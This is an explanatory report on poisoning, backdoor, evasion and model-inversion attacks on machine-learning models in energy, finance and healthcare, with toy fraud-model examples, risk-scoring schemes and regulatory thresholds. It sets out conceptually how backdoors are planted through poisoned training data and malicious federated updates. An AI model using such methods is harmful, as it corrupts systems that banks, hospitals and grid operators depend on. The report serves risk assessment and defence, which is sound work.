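# Data poisoning, model inversion and evasion attacks in energy, finance and healthcare, and how severe they are

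## What are data poisoning, model inversion and evasion?

Data poisoning, model inversion and evasion are three kinds of attack on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the trained model makes mistakes. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make an unchanged model give a wrong output. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs or internal numbers to infer private facts or reconstruct the data it learned from, and the model may still work correctly. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and much of its early work, in the 2000s, was on spam filters and detectors for computer worms.

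Energy, finance and healthcare all rely on models that could suffer these attacks. Power companies use them to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, support state estimation (computing a grid's voltages and power flows from noisy meter readings), and spot faults, intrusions and electricity theft. Banks and trading firms use them to flag fraud and money laundering, score credit applicants and decide trades. Hospitals use them to read scans, predict from records which patients will get worse, and draft or summarise clinical text. Most of these are predictive models, which take in a record or an image and return a number or a category. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) found that predictive models still dominated industrial use, ahead of generative ones such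 as chatbots. They also list attacks on tabular data, including poisoning of healthcare and business models, evasion of financial models and privacy attacks on health data.

### Training and use

A toy fraud model is enough to show all three attacks. It reads two facts about a card payment: the amount, scaled to a number a, and the time of day, coded as b, which is 1 at night and 0 otherwise. It computes a score

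z = 2a + b − 3

and flags the payment if z is above 0. So it flags night payments with a above 1 and daytime payments with a above 1.5. (A real fraud model would have many more inputs and a far messier formula, but the attacks work on the same principle.)

The numbers 2, 1 and −3 are the model's parameters, and nobody typed them in. During training, an algorithm received past payments, each with a label, "fraud" or "honest", and adjusted the parameters to make the model's answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. The measure of disagreement is the loss. Write θ for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Training then looks for

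the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) over the training data.

After that the bank deploys the model. The parameters stay fixed, new payments arrive without labels, and the model scores them.

The two stages overlap in practice because operators retrain their models, so a power company's training data may include recent sensor readings. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch industrial control systems for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift over time. An attacker who can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining teaches the detector to treat them as normal, so it misses a real attack later.

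### Where the attacks fit in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack on a predictive model by the stage at which it happens, the property it violates, and the capabilities and knowledge the attacker needs. The properties come from ordinary computer security. An integrity violation makes the model produce the answers the attacker wants. An availability breakdown stops people from getting timely and reliable service, which includes ruining the model's overall accuracy even if the server never goes down. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model.

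Three other terms are closely related to poisoning and inversion. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Model poisoning means corrupting the model or its updates directly rather than through the data. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data.

| Attack | Stage | Property violated | What the attacker needs |
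|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Integrity | Control of an input |
| Data poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Integrity | Control of training data and of a later input |
| Model poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of the parameters or updates |
| Model inversion | Use | Privacy | Query access or a copy of the model |
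| Membership inference | Use | Privacy | Query access or a copy of the model |

The table is simplified. For instance, an attacker who can change a model's source code can plant a backdoor without touching the data. The taxonomy also lists a "label limit" among the attacker's capabilities, although it is a restriction, because the attacker can submit training examples but can't choose their labels. This restriction is realistic in all three sectors. Banks take many of their fraud labels from customers' complaints and hospitals take many of their scan labels from radiologists, and an outsider seldom controls either.

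Attackers differ in what they know about a system as well as in what they control. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the form of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. For the fraud model, a white-box attacker knows the formula, while a black-box attacker sees only which payments go through. Vassilev and colleagues note that black-box attacks are more practical and that white-box attacks serve mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. One common version assumes that the attacker knows how the defender turns raw data into model inputs, an assumption the taxonomy identifies as important in finance and healthcare.

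Published results often depend heavily on which of these assumptions the researchers made. A successful white-box attack on a hospital's model shows that the weakness exists, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit it.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft keeps the same hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge but focuses on agentic systems, which take actions on a user's behalf. The March 2025 edition is still the natural reference for grid forecasts, fraud scores and diagnostic models.

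### Evasion

The standard formula for evasion comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the input, that will

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

The parameters θ stay fixed, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually let each pixel change by an amount too small for a person to notice.

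A fraudulent night payment with a = 1.2 and b = 1 scores 2.4 + 1 − 3 = 0.4, so the model flags it. If the fraudster cuts the amount to a = 0.9, the score falls to −0.2 and the payment passes. If the fraudster won't go below a = 1.1, the score is still at least 0.2 and the attack fails. The fraudster could also keep the full amount and wait until morning, when a = 1.2 and b = 0 give a score of −0.6 and the payment passes.

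So the outcome depends on S at least as much as on the model. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants, but this rate is hard to interpret without knowing which changes they allowed. Limiting attacks to realistic changes is a serious difficulty outside image recognition. A fraudster can choose the amount of a payment but can't rewrite the cardholder's history at the bank, and falsified meter readings have to look physically possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in network security, where two research groups found that methods borrowed from image recognition produced inputs that could not exist as real traffic.

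An attacker with white-box access can find δ mostly with calculus. The attacker computes how steeply the loss rises with each part of the input, takes a small step in the direction that increases it, moves the result back inside S if it has left, and repeats. Black-box attackers can send many slightly different inputs and observe the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A bank would probably notice a thousand test payments from one card, so that number is less alarming for fraud models than for an image classifier on a public website. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the result on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories.

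The same formula suggests a defence. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacked inputs during training and teaches the model to give the right answer on them. The developer minimises over θ the same quantity that the attacker maximises over δ. Mądry and colleagues trained networks in this way to recognise handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Under their strongest attacks, the best digit network stayed above 89% accuracy, but the photograph network reached only 46%. Those figures are now out of date. According to the 2025 taxonomy, adversarial training is one of three classes of defence that have held up against stronger attacks, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and building a model that resists evasion while staying accurate "remains an open problem".

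The other two defences are randomised smoothing and formal verification. Smoothing takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, but it too lowers accuracy. Verification proves mathematically that no allowed change to the input can alter the answer, but it scales badly to large networks.

### Data poisoning

A poisoner has a harder problem, because the effect of a bad example shows up only after training. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers whose framework the NIST taxonomy later drew on, write it as one optimisation inside another. Let D be the honest training data, P the attacker's examples and G the attacker's gain. The attacker will

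choose P to maximise G(θ′), where θ′ minimises the average loss on D and P together.

In the inner part, the victim trains the model as usual, in good faith. In the outer part, the attacker anticipates the result of that training. The attack is indiscriminate and threatens availability if G is the model's error on all clean cases, or targeted and threatens integrity if G is its error on a few chosen cases.

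Suppose that someone slips frauds labelled "honest" into the bank's training data, and that training on them moves the constant in the formula from −3 to −3.5. The original payment, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, now scores −0.1 and passes, although the fraudster has not changed it. The model now also passes every night payment with a between 1 and 1.25 and every daytime payment with a between 1.5 and 1.75, whoever makes them. Unlike an evader, a poisoner doesn't have to disguise each payment separately, because the error persists until somebody retrains the model on clean data.

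Vassilev and colleagues point out that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in routine measures of accuracy. A bank that tests its model on trustworthy cases, for example, would see it missing more fraud. But if the test cases come from the same corrupted source as the training data, the poisoned model will look accurate.

Changing only the labels, as in this example, is called label flipping. It is the simplest form of poisoning, but finding the best labels to flip is computationally intractable, so attackers use approximations. Ruining a whole model this way may also require flipping a large share of the labels. Researchers also study clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker who cannot control the labels subtly alters the examples, so that a human expert still labels them correctly but the model learns the wrong patterns from them.

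The share of data that an attacker must control is a natural measure of how realistic an attack is, and the older literature assumed that attackers could control a large share. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount, which would be ten million records for a bank with a hundred million past payments.

An attacker can also reach a model by routes other than the bank's own records. Cinà and colleagues consider a victim who downloads a ready-made model from an untrusted source and adapts it, and one who hands all of the training to an outside company. In the second case, a malicious contractor controls everything, but the finished model has to perform well because the customer will test it.

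Backdoors fit that constraint. For example, the fraud model could have a third input c, which is 1 if the payment's reference contains a certain rare word and 0 otherwise. If poisoned training gives c a weight of −2, payments without the word get the same scores as before, and the bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the model. The fraudster's payment, with the word added, scores 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and passes. Among the attacks in the NIST taxonomy, only backdoors require control over both the training data and a later input. This makes them harder to arrange than plain poisoning, but they are also harder to notice. Many known defences assume a trigger with a fixed pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and according to the taxonomy they will probably work less well against subtler triggers.

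Federated learning, in which several parties train a joint model by sharing model updates while keeping their raw data, opens another route for poisoning. Hospitals that may not pool their patients' records, for example, can each train a copy of the model on their own patients and send the parameter changes to a server, which combines them into a joint model. This protects the records from direct exposure, but it also prevents anyone else from inspecting what a participant trained on. A compromised hospital can even skip the data and send a malicious update, which is called model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues report that lowering the joint model's overall accuracy usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants. Causing errors on a few chosen cases or planting a backdoor takes fewer resources, though most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part.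 Servers can try to discard unusual updates, but a determined attacker can make a malicious update look ordinary.

### Model inversion and membership inference

In model inversion the attacker runs the reasoning backwards, from output to input. Some facts about a case are known, one value v is hidden, and the attacker has seen what the model returned. The best guess is

the v that maximises P(v) × P(output | known facts, v),

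where P(v) is how common the value is in general and the other factor is how well it would explain the output.

Suppose somebody knows that a customer made a payment with a = 1.2 and that the model flagged it, but doesn't know when the payment took place. At night (b = 1) the score would have been 0.4. By day (b = 0) it would have been −0.6, and the model would not have flagged the payment. So the payment took place at night. The same reasoning applies if b stands for something more private, such as a diagnosis.

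The inference does not always work. The bank's system flags a payment with a = 2 at any hour and never flags one with a = 0.8, so in both cases the output reveals nothing about b, and the attacker has only P(v), the general odds. The flag reveals b only for amounts between 1 and 1.5. If the system returned the score z itself, however, the attacker could calculate b for every payment as z − 2a + 3. How much an attacker can infer can therefore depend as much on the detail in the model's output as on the model itself.

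Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) named model inversion in *Privacy in pharmacogenetics*. They studied models that estimate a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genetic and background information, and showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, a follow-up by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, extended the idea to attacks that use the confidence values a model returns with its answers. If the hidden value is a face or a whole record rather than a single number, the attacker has to search for it by optimisation. White-box access helps because the attacker can follow the model's gradients, but *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) notes that black-box attacks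 that use generative models can give better reconstructions than their white-box equivalents.

In the fraud example, the attacker learned something about a payment that the model scored. That payment did not have to be in the training data. People disagree about whether such a guess is a leak or just sound statistics.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than new ones, so the simplest attack is to compute the model's loss on the record and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. This can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

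The main formal protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training, and a number, ε, sets how strict the limit is. In the basic version, including or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e to the power ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. The limit applies to membership inference and to the reconstruction of training records, whatever method the attacker uses. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, so practitioners often choose a loose limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. That allows a factor in the hundreds of millions, which is close to no guarantee in the worst case, although the protection in practice is hard to estimate and may be a good deal better.

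### What "model inversion" covers

Researchers use "model inversion" for different attacks, which can mislead readers. In the warfarin study, it meant inferring one sensitive attribute of one person. Vassilev and colleagues call that attribute inference and reserve "model inversion" for reconstructing a typical member of a class, such as an average-looking face for a given name. In their account, model inversion cannot return an actual training record. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes much the same distinction. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy-enhancing technologies, treats model inversion as another name for data reconstruction and classifies attribute inference under membership inference, while *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies attribute inference under model inversion. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*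 (2025) also includes gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from the updates that participants share in federated learning. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) uses a still broader definition, which covers attacks that start from a model's outputs, gradients or internal representations.

Two papers can both report a successful model inversion when one has guessed a column in a table and the other has recovered a recognisable scan. To compare sectors, this report defines model inversion broadly, as using a model's outputs or parameters to infer private attributes or reconstruct the data behind it, and specifies which of the two the attacker achieved in each case. It treats gradient inversion separately because that attack requires access to the updates in federated learning. Membership inference is also separate, because the attacker already has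 the record and learns only whether the model was trained on it.

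## How is the severity of an attack on an AI system judged?

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm an attack does if it succeeds. Likelihood is the chance that somebody attempts the attack and succeeds, and risk combines the two. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, draws a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where an assessor needs both the magnitude of the harm and the probability of the event to determine the level of risk. An attack that could black out a city but needs a dozen insiders may carry less risk than an easy attack that gets a few fraudulent payments through every day.

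Most experiments on these attacks report a fall in accuracy or an attack success rate, not how much harm an attack would do or how likely it is. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores a million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and worth €500 each on average. An attack that makes the model miss every fraud lowers its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points and costs up to €500,000 a month. If an attack instead makes the model flag 2% of the honest payments, accuracy falls by about 2 points, but the damage is mostly annoyed customers and wasted staff time. A fall in accuracy also can't measure the harm from model inversion, which doesn't lower accuracy.

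Harm also depends on how people use the model's output, which accuracy on a test set doesn't measure. A grid operator with plenty of spare capacity can cope with a bad demand forecast, but the same forecast would cause trouble on the hottest evening of the year. A radiologist who reads every scan may catch a tumour that a manipulated model missed, but if the hospital uses the model to choose which scans the radiologist reads, the radiologist may never see that one.

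### FRAME: a risk score for each attack

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, August 2025) proposes a way to derive a risk score from published experiments. The method ranks the attacks that a particular attacker, such as a customer or an employee, could make on a particular model, and scores each from 0 to 10.

The system's owner starts by filling in a questionnaire. Some questions ask how easily the attacker could meet the conditions an attack needs, such as altering the training data or seeing the model's outputs. Each answer becomes a number between 0 and 1, called a feasibility factor, and the method multiplies the factors that the attack requires:

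F = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

An attack that needs three conditions, at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, gets 0.2. The method calculates F separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as tampering with a sensor. It then takes logarithms and rescales them, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

N = (log(F + ε) − min) ÷ (max − min),

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Some attacks score zero regardless. If a bank's customers see only whether a payment goes through, for example, the method rules out any attack that needs the model's exact score or its parameters.

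The next ingredient is a success rate, R, from a database of published attacks. If the database holds experiments that match both the attack and the system, the method uses only those. Otherwise it loosens the match in stages and takes a weighted average, in which looser matches count for less. The likelihood of a digital or a physical attack is L = N × R, and the two combine as

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).

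The owner also rates, from 0 to 1, how serious each possible consequence would be, such as wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses or exposure of the training data. Here the paper contains a mistake. Its fifth equation gives the total impact as

I = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …,

where each s is one of the owner's ratings. This product shrinks as the ratings rise, but according to the text beside it the total should grow with both the number of impacts and their severity. The text implies

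I = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …,

which has the same form as the formula for combining digital and physical attacks. The final risk score is 10 × L × I, with a ceiling of 10.

Suppose an attack has a rescaled feasibility of 0.6, a digital success rate of 0.7 and no physical route, and the owner rates its two impacts at 0.8 and 0.5. The likelihood is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The corrected impact is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The risk score is therefore 0.42 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.8. With the printed equation, the impact would be 0.1 and the score 0.4.

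The error is probably in the write-up rather than the calculations. Shapira and colleagues tested a system that allocates satellite beams, and the top attack on it scored 7.4. Under the printed equation, an attack could score that high only if the system's owner had rated every impact at about 0.26 or less. But Shapira and colleagues attribute the high scores to how crucial availability and integrity are for that system.

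Rescaling feasibility is a more serious limitation when comparing sectors. Suppose the raw feasibility of attacks on a hospital's model runs from 0.005 to 0.5, and one attack is at 0.05. That is halfway on a logarithmic scale, so its rescaled value is 0.5. If the hospital then made every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled value would still be 0.5, because both ends of the range would also fall tenfold. The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system, but a 6 at a hospital and a 4 at a bank don't show that the hospital is in more danger.

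The success rates have problems too. Of the publications in the database, 56% are on computer vision and 21% on cybersecurity, so a success rate given for a load-forecasting model could easily come mostly from attacks on image classifiers. Over 80% of the records are of attacks on integrity, which leaves little evidence on privacy attacks such as model inversion. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract the records from papers, and when they checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, which probably pushes the rates up.

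The method also miscalculates the effect of defences. If the owner adopts adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old risk score by the attack's success rate against models trained that way, but the old score already includes a success rate. In the example above, if the defence cut success from 0.7 to 0.3, the score should fall from 3.8 to 1.6, but their rule gives 1.1. Even a defence that left the success rate at 0.7 would appear to cut the risk by 30%.

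Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems, none of them in energy, finance or healthcare: the satellite system, a model that ranks customer reviews, a malware filter for email, a traffic controller for mobile networks, an image-quality ranker and a product-relevance classifier. People who worked on each system answered the questionnaire and later generally agreed that the attacks at the top of the list were the most important. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning rated the overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They also wanted a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many.

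These ratings are good evidence that the rankings look sensible to experts, although the specialists saw the rankings before judging them. They provide very little evidence that the rankings predict harm, because the study did not compare the scores with real incidents.

### How security teams score vulnerabilities

Most companies already score ordinary software flaws, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. In the current version, 4.0, an analyst rates how an attacker could reach a flaw and what the attack would do to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives a base score from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), this score measures severity, not risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes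 it as a worst case that ignores the particular system, which users should adjust for current threats and their own circumstances. However, CVSS uses "severity" more loosely than the definition above, because a flaw that is easy to exploit gets a higher base score than an equally harmful one that is hard to exploit.

CVSS has no categories for the three attacks, so an analyst has to translate them into losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, much as in the NIST taxonomy. The analyst can rate each loss only as none, low or high, which is crude for model inversion, where the attacker may obtain one attribute or a whole record. Version 4.0 lets the analyst score effects on other systems separately, so a corrupted load forecaster and the grid that depends on it get their own ratings. Users can also raise the score if an attack could injure people.

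A harder problem is that CVSS was designed for specific flaws that a vendor can patch, whereas evasion attacks exploit a weakness that most trained models share to some degree. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has built an AI scoring system, AIVSS, on top of CVSS 4.0. Its version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026. The assessor rates ten features of the AI system at 0, 0.5 or 1, including how far it acts without human approval, which tools it controls and whether it keeps a memory. The total T then raises the CVSS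 base score B:

score = (B + (10 − B) × T/10 × threat) × mitigation.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1, for weak or no protection, down to 0.67.

Suppose a flaw has a base score of 6, a demonstrated exploit and no protection. In a fraud model that only returns a number, T might be 1, giving a final score of 6.4 (Medium). In an autonomous agent with a T of 9, the same flaw scores 9.5 (Critical). AIVSS therefore adds very little to CVSS for the predictive models that banks, hospitals and power companies mostly use. Its ten risk categories all concern agents. None is evasion, model inversion or the poisoning of a predictive model, though the categories for manipulated memory and compromised suppliers overlap with poisoning. An earlier draft,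 OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, suited predictive models better because it scored a model's robustness and the sensitivity of its data.

OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores or draw conclusions from small differences, because a step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. The same caution seems wise for FRAME, which reports scores to three decimal places.

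Of these schemes, only Microsoft's lists evasion and inversion and assigns them severity levels. It rates evasion as Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions without that user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to do something first, such as click a link. An attack that only changes the model's output gets neither rating. This makes sense for a software company protecting its customers' accounts, but with a diagnostic model or a fraud detector, the harm comes from the wrong output itself.

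For privacy attacks, Microsoft's rating depends on how sensitive the data are, provided that the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy:

| What the attacker obtains | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
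| The model's architecture or parameters | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft gives the same severity rating to two kinds of model inversion: inferring one attribute and reconstructing a whole record. It rates theft of a confidential model as more severe than recovery of a confidential patient record, though few hospitals would rank them that way.

Microsoft's current severity classification has no rating for data poisoning. An early supplement to Microsoft's guidelines (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) described poisoning, inversion and evasion but gave no severity levels. The classification launched with three categories of AI vulnerability, including one for manipulation of a model during training (Microsoft, 2023), but the current version no longer has that category. Microsoft (2026) reaffirmed in May that its severity ratings depend on both real-world impact and exploitability,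 so they too mix harm with ease of attack.

### What each sector counts as harm

Regulators in energy, finance and healthcare have their own thresholds for a serious event. They wrote most of these rules without machine learning in mind, but the rules measure harm in the units that matter to the people who suffer it.

For the power grid, severity is measured in lost load and customers without power. A US utility has to report a disturbance to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417 if it causes an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of firm load for 15 minutes or more, or leaves more than 50,000 customers without power for an hour or more. Firm load is demand the utility has committed to serve, and 300 megawatts is roughly the average demand of 250,000 American homes.

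The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, rates control systems in advance by how much damage their misuse could do. Under its standard CIP-002, the systems of a control centre that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation have a high impact rating. Systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts at a single power plant within 15 minutes have a medium rating. A corrupted day-ahead forecast takes hours to do any damage, so a forecasting model may fall outside the ratings because of the 15-minute limit, however large the eventual shortfall.

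In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of a list of thresholds, among them:

- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions, by number or value
- costs and losses above €100,000
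- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical function

If an incident affects critical services and involves malicious access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses, it doesn't have to meet a second threshold.

The imaginary bank that lost €500,000 to missed frauds would pass the threshold for losses but might pass no other. It is also debatable whether evasion counts as an incident under DORA. The definition requires an event that compromises the security of the firm's network and information systems, and a fraudster who makes a carefully chosen payment uses the system as any customer does. Poisoning the bank's training data fits the definition much better.

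Healthcare regulators judge injury and loss of privacy separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places medical devices in Class I, II or III according to the risk they pose to patients, and most AI-enabled devices are in Class II. The class doesn't measure the severity of a particular attack. For individual security flaws, the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use offers a five-level scale of harm: negligible (inconvenience or temporary discomfort), minor, serious, critical and catastrophic (death). The FDA tells manufacturers to combine this rating with how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, rather than with a probability, because past incidents are a poor guide to future attacks. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model inversion and evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider.

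The severity of a privacy attack is measured by the number of people affected. A US hospital must notify the Department of Health and Human Services of a breach of health information within 60 days of discovering it if the breach affects 500 or more people. For smaller breaches, it can wait until after the end of the year. The count doesn't reflect how sensitive the information is. It is unclear whether inferring a patient's diagnosis from a model's answers, without seeing the patient's record, counts as a breach.

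Harms measured in megawatts, euros, injuries and records have no common scale, so any ranking of attacks across the three sectors rests partly on a judgement about how much each kind of harm matters.

### The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a common standard. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

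- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers indirect harm, so it can include a death that results from a doctor trusting a manipulated diagnosis. A blackout is harder to classify because, if the operator restores power within a few hours, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible. Large financial losses might count as harm to property, and model inversion might count as a breach of fundamental rights through data-protection law.

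Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. High-risk systems include credit-scoring models for individuals but not systems that detect financial fraud, so an attack on a fraud model could cost a bank millions and still fall outside the duty. A grid model counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to existing device rules.

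The definition has applied since February 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little effect on models in these sectors until the new dates, because the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

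### US assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure

A US executive order of October 2023 required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, which covered one subsector and all 16 official sectors, including energy, financial services and healthcare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed them and reported in December 2024 that none had measured both the magnitude of harm and its probability.

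Most of the assessments identified threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts. The main gap was likelihood, which only one assessment addressed. GAO didn't link particular findings to sectors, so its findings don't show whether energy, finance or healthcare did better than the rest. The agencies had only 90 days, and the initial guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not fully cover how to evaluate the level of risk. A revised template in August 2024 still did not fully cover likelihood.

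GAO recommended that DHS fix the guidance quickly, and DHS agreed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and a wider review of infrastructure policy then delayed the work. GAO's latest update, from February 2026, still listed the recommendation as open, and DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

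## What can falsified readings and forecasts do to a power grid's models?

Grid operators use machine learning to predict demand and, increasingly, to check incoming meter readings for signs of attack. An attacker can push a demand forecast up or down by falsifying weather data, or distort state estimation, and with it the operator's picture of the grid, by falsifying meter readings. Both attacks leave the models unchanged, unlike poisoning, which alters a forecasting model during training.

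Most of the evidence below comes from simulations on the IEEE test systems, which are model grids named for their number of buses. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect.

### From a weather forecast to a power cut

Large power stations can take hours to start, so the operator decides the day before which ones to run, a step called unit commitment. The operator looks for the cheapest set of generators that can meet the forecast demand for each hour with some reserve, given their start-up costs, their minimum running times and how fast they can change output. On the day, economic dispatch divides the actual demand among the committed generators. If they can't cover it, the operator has to find power elsewhere or cut off some customers, which is called load shedding.

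Suppose tomorrow's peak will be 1,000 megawatts and the operator always commits 5% more generation than the forecast. With a correct forecast, it commits 1,050 megawatts. If an attacker lowers the forecast by 10%, the operator commits 945 megawatts and ends up 55 megawatts short, so some customers may lose their supply. If the attacker raises the forecast by 10%, the operator commits 1,155 megawatts and pays for 105 megawatts that it doesn't need.

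Temperature is an easy way in. Demand depends heavily on heating and air conditioning, and operators often get temperature forecasts from outside companies over the internet. In 2019, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, described an attacker who looks for false temperatures X′ that

minimise γ × f(X′), with X′ within a distance ε of the true inputs.

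Here f is the forecast, and γ is 1 if the attacker wants to lower it and −1 if the attacker wants to raise it. This is an evasion attack like those on the toy fraud model, except that the output is a number of megawatts instead of a category. The attack is black-box, so the attacker either queries the forecasting model or trains a substitute on similar historical data. Chen and colleagues thought attackers could make such queries where a company sells forecasts as an online service. A model that an operator runs itself on a closed network would be much harder to query.

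Changing temperatures by a few degrees was enough to move the forecasts far from their original values. In simulations with real load data, the false forecasts raised operating costs and led to load shedding and unworkable generator schedules. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper from the same group, added an attacker who also knows the grid's layout and can choose which local forecasts to corrupt. On the 14-bus system, this attacker caused load shedding with high probability under various settings.

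These older experiments probably overstate the danger to a large grid, because the simulated operator sheds load as soon as the committed generators fall short. A real operator would first revise its forecast during the day, start fast gas turbines or buy power from its neighbours. The experiments did show that an accurate forecasting model can be very sensitive to small, deliberate errors in its inputs, and that ordinary measures of accuracy don't reveal this sensitivity.

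### Restoring power after an outage

An operator has much less room for error after a blackout. Engineers usually restore a local network in stages, reconnecting a few streets at a time to whatever generators are running. Reconnected customers also draw more than usual, because every fridge and heater comes on at once. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, model this surge as

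P(t) = P₀ × (1 + a × e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)),

where P₀ is normal demand and t₀ is the time of reconnection. For homes in the morning they use a = 1.33 and τ = 11.5 minutes, so demand starts at 2.33 times its normal level and most of the excess is gone within half an hour.

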